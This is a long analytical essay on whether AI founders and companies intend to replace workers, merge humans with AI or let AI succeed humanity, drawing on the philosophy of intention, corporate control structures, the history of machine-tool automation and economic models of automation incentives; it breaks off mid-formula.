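# Whether Powerful Economic Actors Intend to Merge Humans with AI or Replace Them

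## What is claimed, and about whom

Critics of the AI industry accuse the people and companies that control it of wanting to replace human workers, merge humans with machines, or let machines take humanity's place. In a post on 5 October 2026, Elon Musk, who heads the rocket and AI company SpaceX, suggested that humanity could succeed by spreading superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) beyond Earth, even if it served only as the "biological bootloader" for that AI. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. The post can be read as welcoming machines as humanity's successors, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presents it as a new version of an old warning, from a man who still worries about AI safety.

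### Three separate claims

Arguments about such remarks tend to conflate three claims. Labour replacement means AI does so much of the work that employers need far fewer people, or none. Merging means joining human minds or bodies to AI, through brain implants, other interfaces or copying a mind into software. Succession means AIs replace humans as the main intelligent beings, whether or not any humans survive. People who would welcome succession are called successionists.

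A person can want any one of these without the others. The founders of a firm that sells software to answer telephone calls for banks and airlines would be pleased if their customers needed no call-centre staff, since the software is meant to do that work. But their business doesn't require brain implants, and they probably expect future generations of humans to keep running the world.

A company that makes brain–computer interfaces for paralysed patients plainly intends to join a nervous system to a machine. The implant picks up signals from the brain and passes them to a computer, so that someone who cannot move a hand can move a cursor, and AI may well do the decoding. But a patient who can use a keyboard again may also be able to return to work, so any effect on employment would be to increase it.

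Another case is a retired philosopher who thinks silicon minds would be wiser and happier than ours and hopes they inherit the Earth. The philosopher has no interest in an implant, which might only slow those minds down. The wish for succession is sincere, but the philosopher employs nobody, sells nothing and has no power to bring it about.

These cases are invented and simpler than real ones. Real people hold a mixture of aims, some of which conflict. Someone who dreads succession, for example, may favour merging because it could help humans keep up. Still, the cases set a fairly strict limit on what counts as evidence. A chief executive's forecast that office work will end does not show what they think of brain implants, and investing in implants does not show that the investor wants an economy without workers or a planet without people.

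Labour replacement also differs from augmentation and automation, which describe tasks rather than jobs. Augmentation is using AI to help a person do a task better or faster. Automation is using AI to do a task that a person did before. Software that drafts a reply for a call-centre agent to correct and send is an example of augmentation, while software that deals with the caller from start to finish is an example of automation.

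Whether a company augments or automates work does not determine how many people keep their jobs. Suppose 100 call-center agents each handle 40 calls a day, for a total of 4,000, and an AI assistant lets each of them handle 60. If the number of calls stays the same, the firm needs only 67 agents and can let a third of its staff go, even though the software handles no calls itself. If better service raises the number of calls by half, the firm needs all 100. Automation can also leave employment unchanged if the agents move to work that the software does badly. A company that promises to augment its workers is therefore making a promise about their tasks that commits it to little about how many of them it will employ.

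### Who the actors are

The accusation concerns people who could act on such a wish, which excludes the philosopher. A powerful economic actor is a founder, executive, investor or company whose decisions direct large amounts of capital, computing power or employment. The term covers AI developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which choose what AI systems to build. It also covers the large investors who fund those systems and the biggest employers, who decide whether to buy them and what then happens to their staff. Individual founders with voting control of their companies need separate treatment.

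One firm can appear in several of these roles. Amazon develops AI, holds a stake in Anthropic and employs more than a million people. Google holds a stake in Anthropic and competes with it. SpaceX owns Musk's AI laboratory, xAI, but also has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). All these companies gain if demand for AI keeps growing, but this shared interest does not show that they share a plan.

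Founders with voting control matter to a question about intention because their beliefs are decent evidence of what their companies will do. A founder with a majority of the votes can keep to an aim after it stops being profitable, or refuse a profitable step that seems wrong, without risking removal by other shareholders. A hired chief executive's beliefs are not as good a guide, because an executive who pursues a private vision at the expense of profit can lose the job when thousands of shareholders split the votes.

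Musk has almost complete control of SpaceX. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus that the company had to file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, each Class A share, the kind on sale, carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten. Whoever owns all the Class B stock can therefore outvote everyone else once it makes up more than one share in eleven. Musk had 85.1 per cent of the votes before the offering. The company expected him to have about 82.4 per cent afterwards, or 82.3 per cent if the banks handling the sale took up their full option on extra shares.

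The Class B holders also elect a majority of the board by themselves. Fortune (2026) reported a letter of protest in which overseers of large investment funds pointed out that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself. xAI took over the social network X in 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so Musk decides the direction of all three.

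Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a more divided arrangement. A single special share gives the seven co-founders, acting through a jointly owned company, 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, has the power to choose most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it is legally obliged to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose.

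Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the seven founders cannot agree, the founders' share splits its votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the joint company for 90 days. Amazon and Google hold stock with no ordinary vote. Members of the public can buy shares with votes, but the company warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

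The special share carries no right to profits, and each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake in Anthropic. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98 per cent and still keep their say. When voting power depends so little on financial stake, the wish to get richer explains less of how a founder votes, and beliefs have to explain more. An outsider would have to establish those beliefs separately and, at Anthropic, would also have to show that most of the seven founders share an aim and that a board with a majority of trust-appointed directors goes along with it.

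Voting control is common in the technology industry and is not in itself a sign of anything sinister. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Across all industries the share was 41 per cent, against about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) gives an argument for founder control, that it may protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, and one against, that it leaves decisions about safety and access to a small group. Even a founder whom nobody can dismiss has rivals and needs customers, lenders and chips, so control reduces commercial pressure without ending it.

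### Who makes the accusation

Left-wing critics of capital mostly discuss AI replacing workers, though they differ on how deliberate this is. NationofChange's *10 reasons to resist AI* (2026) clearly alleges intent, saying that the most powerful corporations, with governments as accomplices, "wield AI as a weapon to wage class war". Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI* focuses on finance instead. It says that borrowing let the companies that build data centres spend at once what would have taken many years of profits to accumulate, and that this has put more wealth in the hands of a few billionaires. That could be true even if nobody wanted to replace workers. Hart-Landsberg's *Tech Billionaires, the AI Threat, and Resistance* (2026) discusses ideology, describing how Silicon Valley's oligarchs embraced transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome their biological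 limits.

Among labour advocates, People's Democracy (2026), the weekly of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), presents the backlash against AI as working people, students and communities resisting a technology that others are using against them. It also reports that American labour activists signed a Pro-Human AI Declaration together with democratic socialists, church leaders and parts of the political right. Some politicians now say similar things. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) describes populists, particularly on the left, who say AI will concentrate wealth and power even further, and billionaires who are drafting their own remedies for the inequality they expect. The billionaires could expect this inequality without intending it, and their remedies are consistent with either possibility.

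Religious critics and their conservative allies object mainly to merging and to the view of humanity behind it. Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI and the human person, treats transhumanism and posthumanism, which looks beyond the human being, as narratives that underlie the technology's promises. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* stresses the serious dangers of both and quotes the pope's call to free technology from "monopolistic control". Bucar (2026), a scholar of religion, comes closest to a claim about intention in *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*. She argues that technology leaders have an eschatology, a set of beliefs about how history ends, and that it shapes the AI they build in private.

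The science writer Adam Becker attacks the same vision on secular grounds in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed* summarizes his argument that a future in which AI carries humans past their biological limits and into space is both implausible and morally fraught. Its implausibility does not count against the accusation, because people can intend something they will never achieve and can do damage while pursuing it.

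AI safety researchers worry most about something like succession, but few think the companies want it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They accuse the developers of recklessness, which would be true even if every founder sincerely hoped for a human future.

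### Why it matters whether anyone intends it

These critics agree more about the harm than about its cause, but which remedy could work depends on the cause. If a particular founder aims at one of the three outcomes, it makes sense to restrain that founder through courts, regulators, business partners, or shareholders where they have the votes, because someone with other aims in the same position would act differently.

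If instead almost any firm in the same position would do the same thing, because it is profitable or because a competitor would otherwise do it, removing the founder would achieve very little. A ban on one company's call-centre software would send the contracts to its rivals, and the agents would still lose their jobs a few months later. Only rules that bind everyone would change the result, such as taxes, employment law, liability for harm, or limits on every developer.

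Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who found his own works in AI companies' training data, argues for this second view of the problem in *Extinction-level capitalism*. He holds that AI could gradually corrode liberal democracy while working exactly as intended. It would only need to amplify existing trends, above all the concentration of capital, and it could do so even as most people's material lives improve. On his account, this requires no malign actor, so proof that every chief executive meant well would not rule it out.

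His argument is strongest for companies that have to follow the market, and weaker for those where one person can choose to ignore it. General rules mostly work by changing what is profitable. A tax on automation would discourage a firm that automates to save money. It would have much less effect on a founder who believed the company's purpose was to create machine successors to humans, could afford the tax, and could outvote any shareholders who objected.

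## How to tell an intention from an incentive or a foreseen effect

A founder who would keep automating even at a loss can look, for years, exactly like a firm that automates only to save money, because both buy the software and lay people off. They differ in their aims, and philosophers of action have found fairly exact ways to describe that difference.

### Reasons, plans and side effects

Anscombe argues in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, roughly the sense that calls for the person's reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person did not know they were doing it, but it does apply if they did it for no particular reason, because "no particular reason" is still an answer.

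Anscombe's main example is a man working a pump. He moves his arm, which drives the pump, which fills the tank of a house, which poisons the people inside. These all describe one action. If he does each thing in order to bring about the next, he intends all of them. But he might know that the water is poisonous and say that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe defined intentional action by a range of answers a person could give, and she held that this answer falls outside it because it gives no reason for poisoning anybody. She also questioned whether people can settle what their intentions are just by stating them. A man who had put the poison in the water himself could hardly use the same excuse.

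Anscombe's question "Why?" also helps separate a forecast from an intention. Suppose a chief executive says that AI will do half the company's work within five years. If the executive's reason is how fast the models are improving, the remark is a forecast, and the executive may even regret it. If the reason is that wages are the company's largest cost, the remark expresses an intention. Because the same words can express either, a quotation without the speaker's reasons is often not enough to tell which was meant.

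*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) starts from plans for the future, whereas Anscombe started from action. People decide in advance what they will do, and these plans guide their later thinking. A runner who intends to reach the track by 9 a.m. will work out how to get there. The same runner expects the marathon to wear down their sneakers but doesn't intend it, so they don't work out how to wear the sneakers down or run an extra lap if the sneakers survive.

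*Contrastive Intentions* (Peet 2022) draws three marks of intention from Bratman's later work. Someone who intends a result faces the problem of how to achieve it, cannot rationally adopt options that would prevent it while still intending it, and will usually try to bring it about. None of these has to be true of someone who merely foresees the result.

The legal philosopher R. A. Duff offers a simpler check, which is to ask whether the action would have failed without the result. His *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* discusses a Mr Barrett, who blew a hole in a prison wall to free his Fenian friends. The explosion killed twelve people living nearby, and a court convicted Barrett of murder. Duff argues that Barrett did not intend those deaths, even if he was certain of them, because his plan would have worked just as well had everyone lived.

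Much of this thinking developed around the doctrine of double effect, a principle of Catholic moral philosophy dating back at least to Thomas Aquinas. Di Nucci quotes a 1949 version that sets four conditions for permitting an act with both a good and a bad effect. The act itself must be good or morally neutral, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a serious enough reason to permit the bad effect.

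The standard illustration is Bratman's pair of bomber pilots, quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. One bombs a school to kill the children and terrorise the population. The other bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also destroy the school next door, and has worried about this a good deal. If someone evacuated the children the night before, the first pilot would need a new target, while the second would be relieved.

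The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes a weaker, secular form of the principle, in which a reason that justifies causing harm as a side effect may not justify causing it as a means. People can also accept the distinction between the two pilots but deny that it matters morally. Asking what AI companies want requires only the distinction.

### Three ways to cut 1,000 jobs

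Suppose an insurer pays 1,000 people a total of $60 million a year to process claims. It installs an AI system that does the same work for $20 million and cuts all 1,000 jobs. Three different sets of aims could lead to these same events.

In one version, the owner wants a company without employees, perhaps believing that human work is obsolete. The job cuts are the goal, so the owner would still buy the system if the supplier raised its price to $70 million.

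In another case, the board wants the $40 million saving. It would keep the staff at a price of $70 million, but at $20 million, cutting the jobs is its means of getting the saving. If department heads quietly find the 1,000 people other work, the insurer will pay $80 million instead of the $60 million it used to pay, so the board will step in with a hiring freeze or more redundancies.

An insurer's board may want to settle claims in an hour instead of three weeks because it is losing customers to a faster rival. It adopts software that does this, which leaves the claims staff with nothing to do. Any job cuts are a foreseen side effect, because the board would consider its plan a complete success even if all the staff found posts in other departments.

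Careful planning of the redundancies would fit any of these cases, because even the board that cares only about speed has to decide on notice periods and severance pay. For Bratman, someone who intends a result looks for ways to make it happen, rather than just managing a result that is coming anyway. A headcount target that the board set before anyone had chosen the software, or a bonus for managers who meet it, would be evidence that the job losses were more than a side effect. But neither would distinguish the owner who wants no employees from the board that wants the $40 million.

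The board that wants the $40 million fully intends the job cuts, because it plans for them and its project partly fails without them. It is also responding to an ordinary commercial incentive, since a saving that large would tempt almost any insurer. A company can therefore replace workers both deliberately and for the money, so people who argue over which it is doing may not disagree. A critic who wants to make a stronger claim has to show that the company would still aim to replace workers if the incentive disappeared.

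The board might object that it intended only to stop paying the salaries, and would gladly have kept the staff on unpaid. This raises what philosophers call the problem of closeness, which is the difficulty of explaining why people count as intending harms that lie close enough to their chosen means (Rozeboom, 2015, *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*). Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution, but the objection is weak here because the board's only realistic way to stop paying 1,000 people is to end their jobs.

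The board that wanted speed is still responsible for the job losses. Rozeboom argues that a decision, unlike an intention, should cover everything a person chooses, including the downsides. His example is a father who cannot both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. If he decides on the interview but treats leaving the child as something that will simply happen, he hasn't properly made up his mind. By the same reasoning, a board that approves a plan with 1,000 redundancies has decided on those redundancies. The minutes would prove that the board made this decision, but not that anyone aimed at the job losses.

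Everyday speech blurs these distinctions. A person can do something intentionally without intending it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) observes of the man at the pump. Whether people call something intentional also seems to depend partly on whether they disapprove of it.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a chairman who starts a programme purely for profit. The chairman is told that the programme will also harm the environment in one version of the story and help it in the other, and in both he says he doesn't care. Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said he harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he did not help it intentionally. Knobe found much the same pattern when he gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant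 who sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire.

The chairman's attitude is the same in both stories. If an insurer expected to cut 1,000 jobs and went ahead, most people would probably say it cut them intentionally. That judgment would be a reasonable way to hold the insurer to account, but a poor guide to what its directors were trying to achieve.

### Whether a company can intend anything

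Most philosophers now treat intention as a state of mind, and a company has no mind in any obvious sense. There are three main responses to this difficulty.

The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company's intentions come from its internal decision structure. This structure consists of an organisation chart, which lays down who has authority over what, and rules for recognising when a decision by those people counts as the company's. If a plan to automate passes through the right committees and fits established policy, then on French's view the company has acted for its own reasons, whatever the directors privately wanted.

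List and Pettit, in *Group agency*, also hold that companies are real agents, over and above the people in them. They define an agent as anything that forms a picture of the world, has goals, and acts on the basis of both, and they think an organisation can be set up to do this. Part of their case for treating the group as more than its members rests on how members' votes combine.

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives the example of three judges who must order a retrial if the trial court wrongly admitted evidence or the police forced a confession.

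| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority rejects each of the two grounds for a retrial, and a different majority votes to hold one. For its ruling to follow from its reasons, the court has to refuse the retrial, although two of its three members favour it. To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes take a position that most of its members reject.

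Sceptics such as John Danley, who replied to French, say that only beings with certain physical and mental properties can intend anything. On this view, a company's personhood is a legal fiction, and only the people inside it have intentions. Critics also doubt that organisation charts describe how firms reach decisions.

Suppose the insurer has three directors who vote unanimously for the AI system. One wants to be rid of employees, another wants the savings and the third wants claims handled faster. French would look for the reason that the company's procedures recorded. Danley would see three people with three aims, and no company intention beyond those. His view is the safer working assumption when the evidence is what individuals said and did, because it keeps us from attributing one director's opinions to the company. But French, List and Pettit are right that a policy can remain in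 place after everyone who voted for it has left.

The dispute matters least where one person can outvote everyone else, as Musk can at SpaceX, and more where control is divided, as at Anthropic.

Courts have had to decide when a company has intent without settling the philosophical question of whether it can. In American federal criminal law, a company is generally liable for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit, so an employee's intent can count as the company's. English courts traditionally looked for intent in the few senior people who acted as the company's directing mind.

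Judges infer what a public body intended from what it wrote and did. In *Arlington Heights* (1977), a case about whether a village had refused to rezone land out of racial bias, the US Supreme Court said that evidence of intent could include the sequence of events before the decision, departures from normal procedure and what members said at the time. The same kinds of evidence can help show what a company intends.

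A legal finding of intent may not show that a person acted in order to produce a result, because some judges have treated near-certain foresight as intention. Jeremy Bentham distinguished direct intention from oblique intention, which covers consequences that a person expects but does not aim to produce. Duff criticises Lord Bridge for suggesting that a man who boards the first available plane out of London intends to go to Manchester simply because he knows the plane is going there. Duff points out that the man would still have escaped if the plane had landed at Luton.

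### Four tests

People outside a company cannot observe what its directors want, but they can look in four places for conduct that the prospect of profit would not explain.

The persistence test is whether an actor carries on after the act stops being profitable. If the price of the system rises to $70 million, the owner who wants no employees carries on, while the board that wants savings stops. The test can mislead in both directions. Firms continue unprofitable projects because they have signed a five-year contract, because a manager is unwilling to admit a mistake, or because they expect profits later. And a founder with a sincere aim will stop if the money runs out.

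The cost test is whether an actor accepts a loss for the sake of the aim, for example by turning down a profitable contract that conflicts with it. Sometimes an actor does this at the outset, so there is no need to wait for conditions to change. The loss has to be one the actor does not expect to recover, because every investment involves spending first and earning later. It also has to be large relative to the actor's wealth. A gift of $100 million from someone worth $200 billion is 0.05 per cent of their fortune, the equivalent of $50 for a person with $100,000. A gift that small could reflect either a deep commitment or a passing interest.

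The audience test is whether an actor states the same aim to people who want to hear different things. Investors may like hearing that a product will save on wages, and employees generally won't. A founder who tells both groups the same thing, and repeats it in private messages, is less likely to be tailoring the story to please them. But a consistent message may only be well rehearsed, some executives have reasons to exaggerate to everybody, and repeating a forecast doesn't make it an intention. Inconsistency is also weak evidence, since tact or legal advice can change the wording while the aim stays the same.

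The design test is whether an actor chooses a design that replaces people when one that augments them would be equally profitable. An example from Peet helps explain why this test is so informative. A billionaire pays a man called Ben $3 million to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben discovers a family inside and keeps pumping, though he does not want to hurt them. Peet argues that Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but does not intend to kill them rather than let them live. Ben would spare them if he could still fill the house.

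Similarly, the insurer's cost-cutting board intends to end 1,000 jobs rather than give up $40 million, but it might not end them if it could keep them at the same profit. In the design test, an actor chooses between those two equally profitable options, so the incentive cannot explain the choice.

Outsiders hardly ever know that two designs would have been equally profitable, which depends on when automation is profitable at all. A firm with no wish to get rid of anyone may also choose the design that replaces people because its suppliers sell nothing else or because its engineers have always worked that way.

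All four tests apply, with some adjustment, to merging and succession as well as to labour replacement. For merging, the relevant choice might be between a brain implant and a headset that worked just as well without surgery. For succession, it would be between an AI that left humans in charge and an equally profitable one that did not. Passing more than one test is stronger evidence of intent, because each result would need a different alternative explanation. For example, a long contract may explain why a firm keeps running a loss-making system, but not why its founder has been describing the same aim to friends for a decade.

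### Machine tools after the Second World War

The historian David Noble made one of the best-known arguments that managers chose a technology to take control from workers. His book *Forces of Production* (1984) is about machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. In the 1940s, skilled machinists set the machine's speed and the depth and order of the cuts, which gave them considerable influence over the pace of work.

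American engineers developed two ways to automate machining. With record-playback, a machinist made one part by hand while a device recorded the machine's movements on tape, and playing the tape back produced copies. With numerical control, a programmer wrote out the movements as numbers from the engineering drawing, usually in an office away from the shop floor. Record-playback still relied on the machinist's skill, whereas numerical control let managers give the most skilled part of the job to someone else. General Electric had a working record-playback system by the late 1940s but did little to sell it, and numerical control became the standard.

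Noble argued that record-playback never got a fair trial, partly because managers wanted control. He placed the choice in the context of the large strikes of 1946, when GE and other manufacturers were fighting their unions over who ran the factory. He also drew on interviews and trade literature in which engineers and managers said openly that the advantage of numerical control was that it gave management control of the process, which record-playback left with the machinist.

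Noble's most striking evidence comes from GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, where from the late 1960s the company let a group of machinists run their numerically controlled machines without a foreman. He says that the experiment worked well and that managers ended it because it threatened their authority.

The same outcome has a good technical explanation. Aircraft makers needed parts with complicated curved surfaces, such as wing sections, which a machinist could barely cut by hand even once. A recording also copies any mistakes in the original, and a design change may mean making the part again, whereas a programmer can change some of the numbers.

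The military explanation is at least as strong. The US Air Force paid for the development of numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1949, and later paid to install more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories. A manufacturer with no views about machinists would still have had reason to take a subsidised machine that its biggest customer wanted it to use. Noble discusses the Air Force's role at length in his book. He thought that military demand, engineers' enthusiasm for mathematical control and managers' desire for authority all favoured numerical control, so his disagreement with the rival accounts is mostly about how much each factor mattered.

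The design test is closest to his argument, but its result is unclear. Record-playback was not an equal alternative for advanced aircraft parts, though it might have been for the simpler parts that most machine shops made. It did not receive the years of public money that the competing design did, so nobody can say what it would have cost after the same amount of development.

Noble's case does better on the audience test because engineers and managers talked about control to one another as well as to outsiders. However, some of what they said was sales talk, and some of it came from interviews many years later.

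His Lynn example comes closest to passing the cost test. If the machinists really did better without a foreman, GE gave up some output to keep its authority. But Lynn is one plant, and GE may have feared having to offer the same terms everywhere else, which could have been expensive.

Control was also worth money. Machinists who set their own pace could hold down output, and a manager who took over the pace could hope to raise it. Like the board that wanted the $40 million, a manager who wanted control for that reason wanted something workers would lose, and wanted it because the company would gain. So Noble could be right about what managers intended, even if an economist could explain most of it by profit. Taking control did not mean doing without machinists. Because tools wear down and castings vary, factories with numerical control still needed skilled people beside the machines to notice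 when a cut was going wrong.

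## How much replacement ordinary incentives explain

A company that cares only about profit will still replace workers, and economists' models of how far it would go provide a benchmark for judging founders' intentions. If any profit-seeking firm would have made the same job cuts, the cuts are weak evidence that a particular founder wanted them for their own sake, however many people lose their jobs.

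### When a machine costs less than a worker

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a collection of tasks. For each task that a machine can do at all, a firm compares the machine's cost per unit of output with the wage divided by the worker's output, and it automates the task if the machine is cheaper. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, write this rule as

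r / γₖ < w / γₗ

where r is the cost of renting the machine, w is the wage, and γₖ and γₗ are the amounts that the machine and the worker produce.

Suppose the insurer's 1,000 claims staff process 6 million claims a year and are paid $60 million in total, or $10 a claim. An AI system at $20 million costs $3.33 a claim, so the insurer buys it, whatever its directors think of their employees. If the supplier later raised its price above $10 a claim, a firm that cared only about profit would start hiring again.

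Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, separate three effects of technology on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the loss of work when machines take over tasks people used to do. The productivity effect raises demand for labour in the tasks people still do. Cheaper production lets firms lower prices and sell more, and it leaves customers with more money to spend elsewhere. The reinstatement effect is the work created by new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. Using data on American industries, they attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

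The balance between these effects depends heavily on how much cheaper the machine is. If the insurer's system cost $57 million a year, or $9.50 a claim, the insurer would still buy it, ending jobs that paid $60 million to save $3 million. If the system cost $20 million, the insurer would end the same jobs but save $40 million, which could pay for noticeably lower premiums. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technology like the $57 million system "so-so" automation, because it is good enough to replace people but not to make anyone much richer.

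So-so automation may be the kind that looks most malicious. A firm following the cost rule would end 1,000 careers to cut its costs by 5 per cent, even though this makes it look as if it doesn't care about its staff, or wants them gone.

Displacement in these models need not mean unemployment. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) assumes a fixed number of workers and wages that adjust until everyone has a job, so displacement only means that tasks move from people to machines. In *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) assume, more realistically, that employers find it hard to cut money wages, so automation causes unemployment unless the central bank stimulates spending. In their model augmentation also reduces the demand for labour at first, so a firm that only gave its staff better tools could also contribute to unemployment.

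The later stages of automation could hurt workers much more than the early ones, according to *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do virtually any intellectual task a person can. If 100 tasks each employ the same number of people and machines take over one, its workers can spread out over the other 99, adding about 1 per cent to each. If machines already do 90 tasks and take over one more, its workers can move to only nine others, adding about 11 per cent to each. Wages can hold up if the economy invests enough of its output in new capital, but the investment needed grows as automation speeds up.

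A firm that follows the cost rule replaces workers whenever machines are cheaper, no matter how many people have already lost their jobs. If machines became cheaper than people at everything, the profit motive alone would lead such firms to replace all their workers.

### How taxes change the comparison

Taxes affect the relative cost of machines and workers. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates effective tax rates in the United States, which take account of deductions and allowances as well as the official rates. It puts the rate on labour at between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent, and the rate on equipment and software at about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. These rates have different bases, since the labour tax falls on what an employer spends on a worker, while the capital tax falls only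 on the return that a machine earns after depreciation.

About half of the fall in the capital rate came from more generous depreciation allowances. A firm normally deducts the cost of a machine from its taxable profits over several years, as the machine wears out. Under bonus depreciation it can deduct some or all of the cost at once, which is worth more because the tax saving arrives sooner. If the firm also borrows to buy the machine and deducts the interest, the tax system can subsidise the purchase.

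Suppose an employer spends $60,000 a year on a worker, who receives $42,000 after tax and would not do the job for less. A machine could do the same work for $50,000, with almost no tax in the price. The firm saves $10,000 by automating, but society wastes $8,000 because it uses $50,000 of equipment for work that someone would have done for $42,000.

On their baseline estimates, the best tax rates would be 18.22 per cent for labour and 26.65 per cent for capital. Moving to those from the 2010s rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent and raise employment by 4.02 per cent. If the existing rates had to stay, the best remedy would be an extra tax of 10.15 per cent on automation, so that firms replaced people only when doing so cut the cost of a task by more than 10.15 per cent. This tax would stop the insurer from buying the $57 million system but not the $20 million one.

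Business-friendly think tanks dispute this. ITIF (2020) disputed the comparison of tax rates in an MIT report on taxes and automation, and warned that higher taxes on machinery would significantly lower wage growth. The Tax Foundation says the economists' example of supermarket self-checkouts leaves out the useful things cashiers could do instead.

ITIF's warning applies more strongly to a general tax on equipment than to a tax on automation alone. Acemoglu and colleagues found that an automation tax worked better when combined with a small cut in capital taxes, since firms should use plenty of machinery in the tasks that machines do well. Their model does let displaced workers move to other tasks. The result depends on employment already being too low because of taxes and other labour market frictions, so that further displacement does more harm than a tiny cost saving can offset.

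Tax bias is poor evidence that anybody wanted to replace workers. Congress passed the bonus allowances as part of economic stimulus plans, and employers who use them are responding to a financial incentive. The bias also explains fairly little of the automation. If correcting it would undo only about one automated task in 25, most automation would have been profitable anyway.

### Why machines that imitate people shift power

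Firms can only choose among machines that somebody has built. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that there has been too much emphasis on AI that imitates people and too little on AI that extends what they can do. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. Since then, Brynjolfsson observes, thousands of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs have, openly or not, aimed to match human intelligence.

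The trap is about bargaining power. Suppose a claims handler earns $60,000 and brings in $100,000 for the insurer. If nobody else can do the job, the insurer loses $100,000 a year when the handler leaves, so it has good reason to agree to a pay rise. Once software can do the same work for $20,000, the insurer has no reason to pay the handler much more than that. It may never have to buy the software, because the option of buying it is enough to hold down the handler's pay. A tool that helped the handler bring in $150,000, but was useless without a skilled person, would strengthen the handler's bargaining position.

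Brynjolfsson expects that workers who become easy to replace will lose economic and political power and depend increasingly on whoever controls the technology. For example, a strike by claims handlers achieves little if software keeps paying the claims. Owners could therefore gain a great deal of power over workers without planning to, although some would presumably welcome it.

Brynjolfsson also thinks augmentation would create far more value in the end, because it leads to new products and abilities instead of cheaper versions of old ones. Companies don't already prefer it, he argues, because technologists, executives and policymakers all face excessive incentives to automate. A firm keeps most of what it saves by cutting a job, at least until competitors catch up, but much of the benefit of a new kind of work may go to employees, customers and imitators.

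His distinction is hard to apply to current AI. The same general-purpose model can assist a worker or replace one, so the developer often leaves that choice to the firms that buy the model. And a researcher who wants a machine to be as capable as a claims handler may not want any claims handler to lose their job. Still, the goal of matching human abilities came before most of the profits, so in this case that goal, and not only financial incentives, helped determine which jobs machines could take.

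### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how replacing workers with machines could leave the owners poorer, even if all of them saw it coming. One would expect the opposite if machines move power and income from workers to owners.

In the model, several identical firms sell to the same market, and each decides at the same time what share of its workers to replace with AI. AI is cheaper than labour, but each further task is harder to automate. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which lowers every firm's sales. In the basic version, wages are fixed and the owners spend none of their profits in this market.

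In an invented example, ten firms can each save $20,000 a year by cutting one job. Each worker earns $60,000, spends half of it on these firms' products and has no other income after losing the job, so each cut also removes $30,000 of demand. That loss is spread equally, costing each firm $3,000 in sales. A firm that cuts a job therefore gains $17,000, while the other nine lose $27,000 between them, leaving the group $10,000 worse off. The table gives the change in one firm's yearly profit.

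| | The other nine keep the job | The other nine cut it |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps the job | $0 | −$27,000 |
| This firm cuts the job | +$17,000 | −$10,000 |

The firm is $17,000 better off if it cuts the job, whatever the others do. All ten firms therefore do so, and each ends up $10,000 poorer than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off.

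In general, a firm starts to automate when

s > ℓ / N

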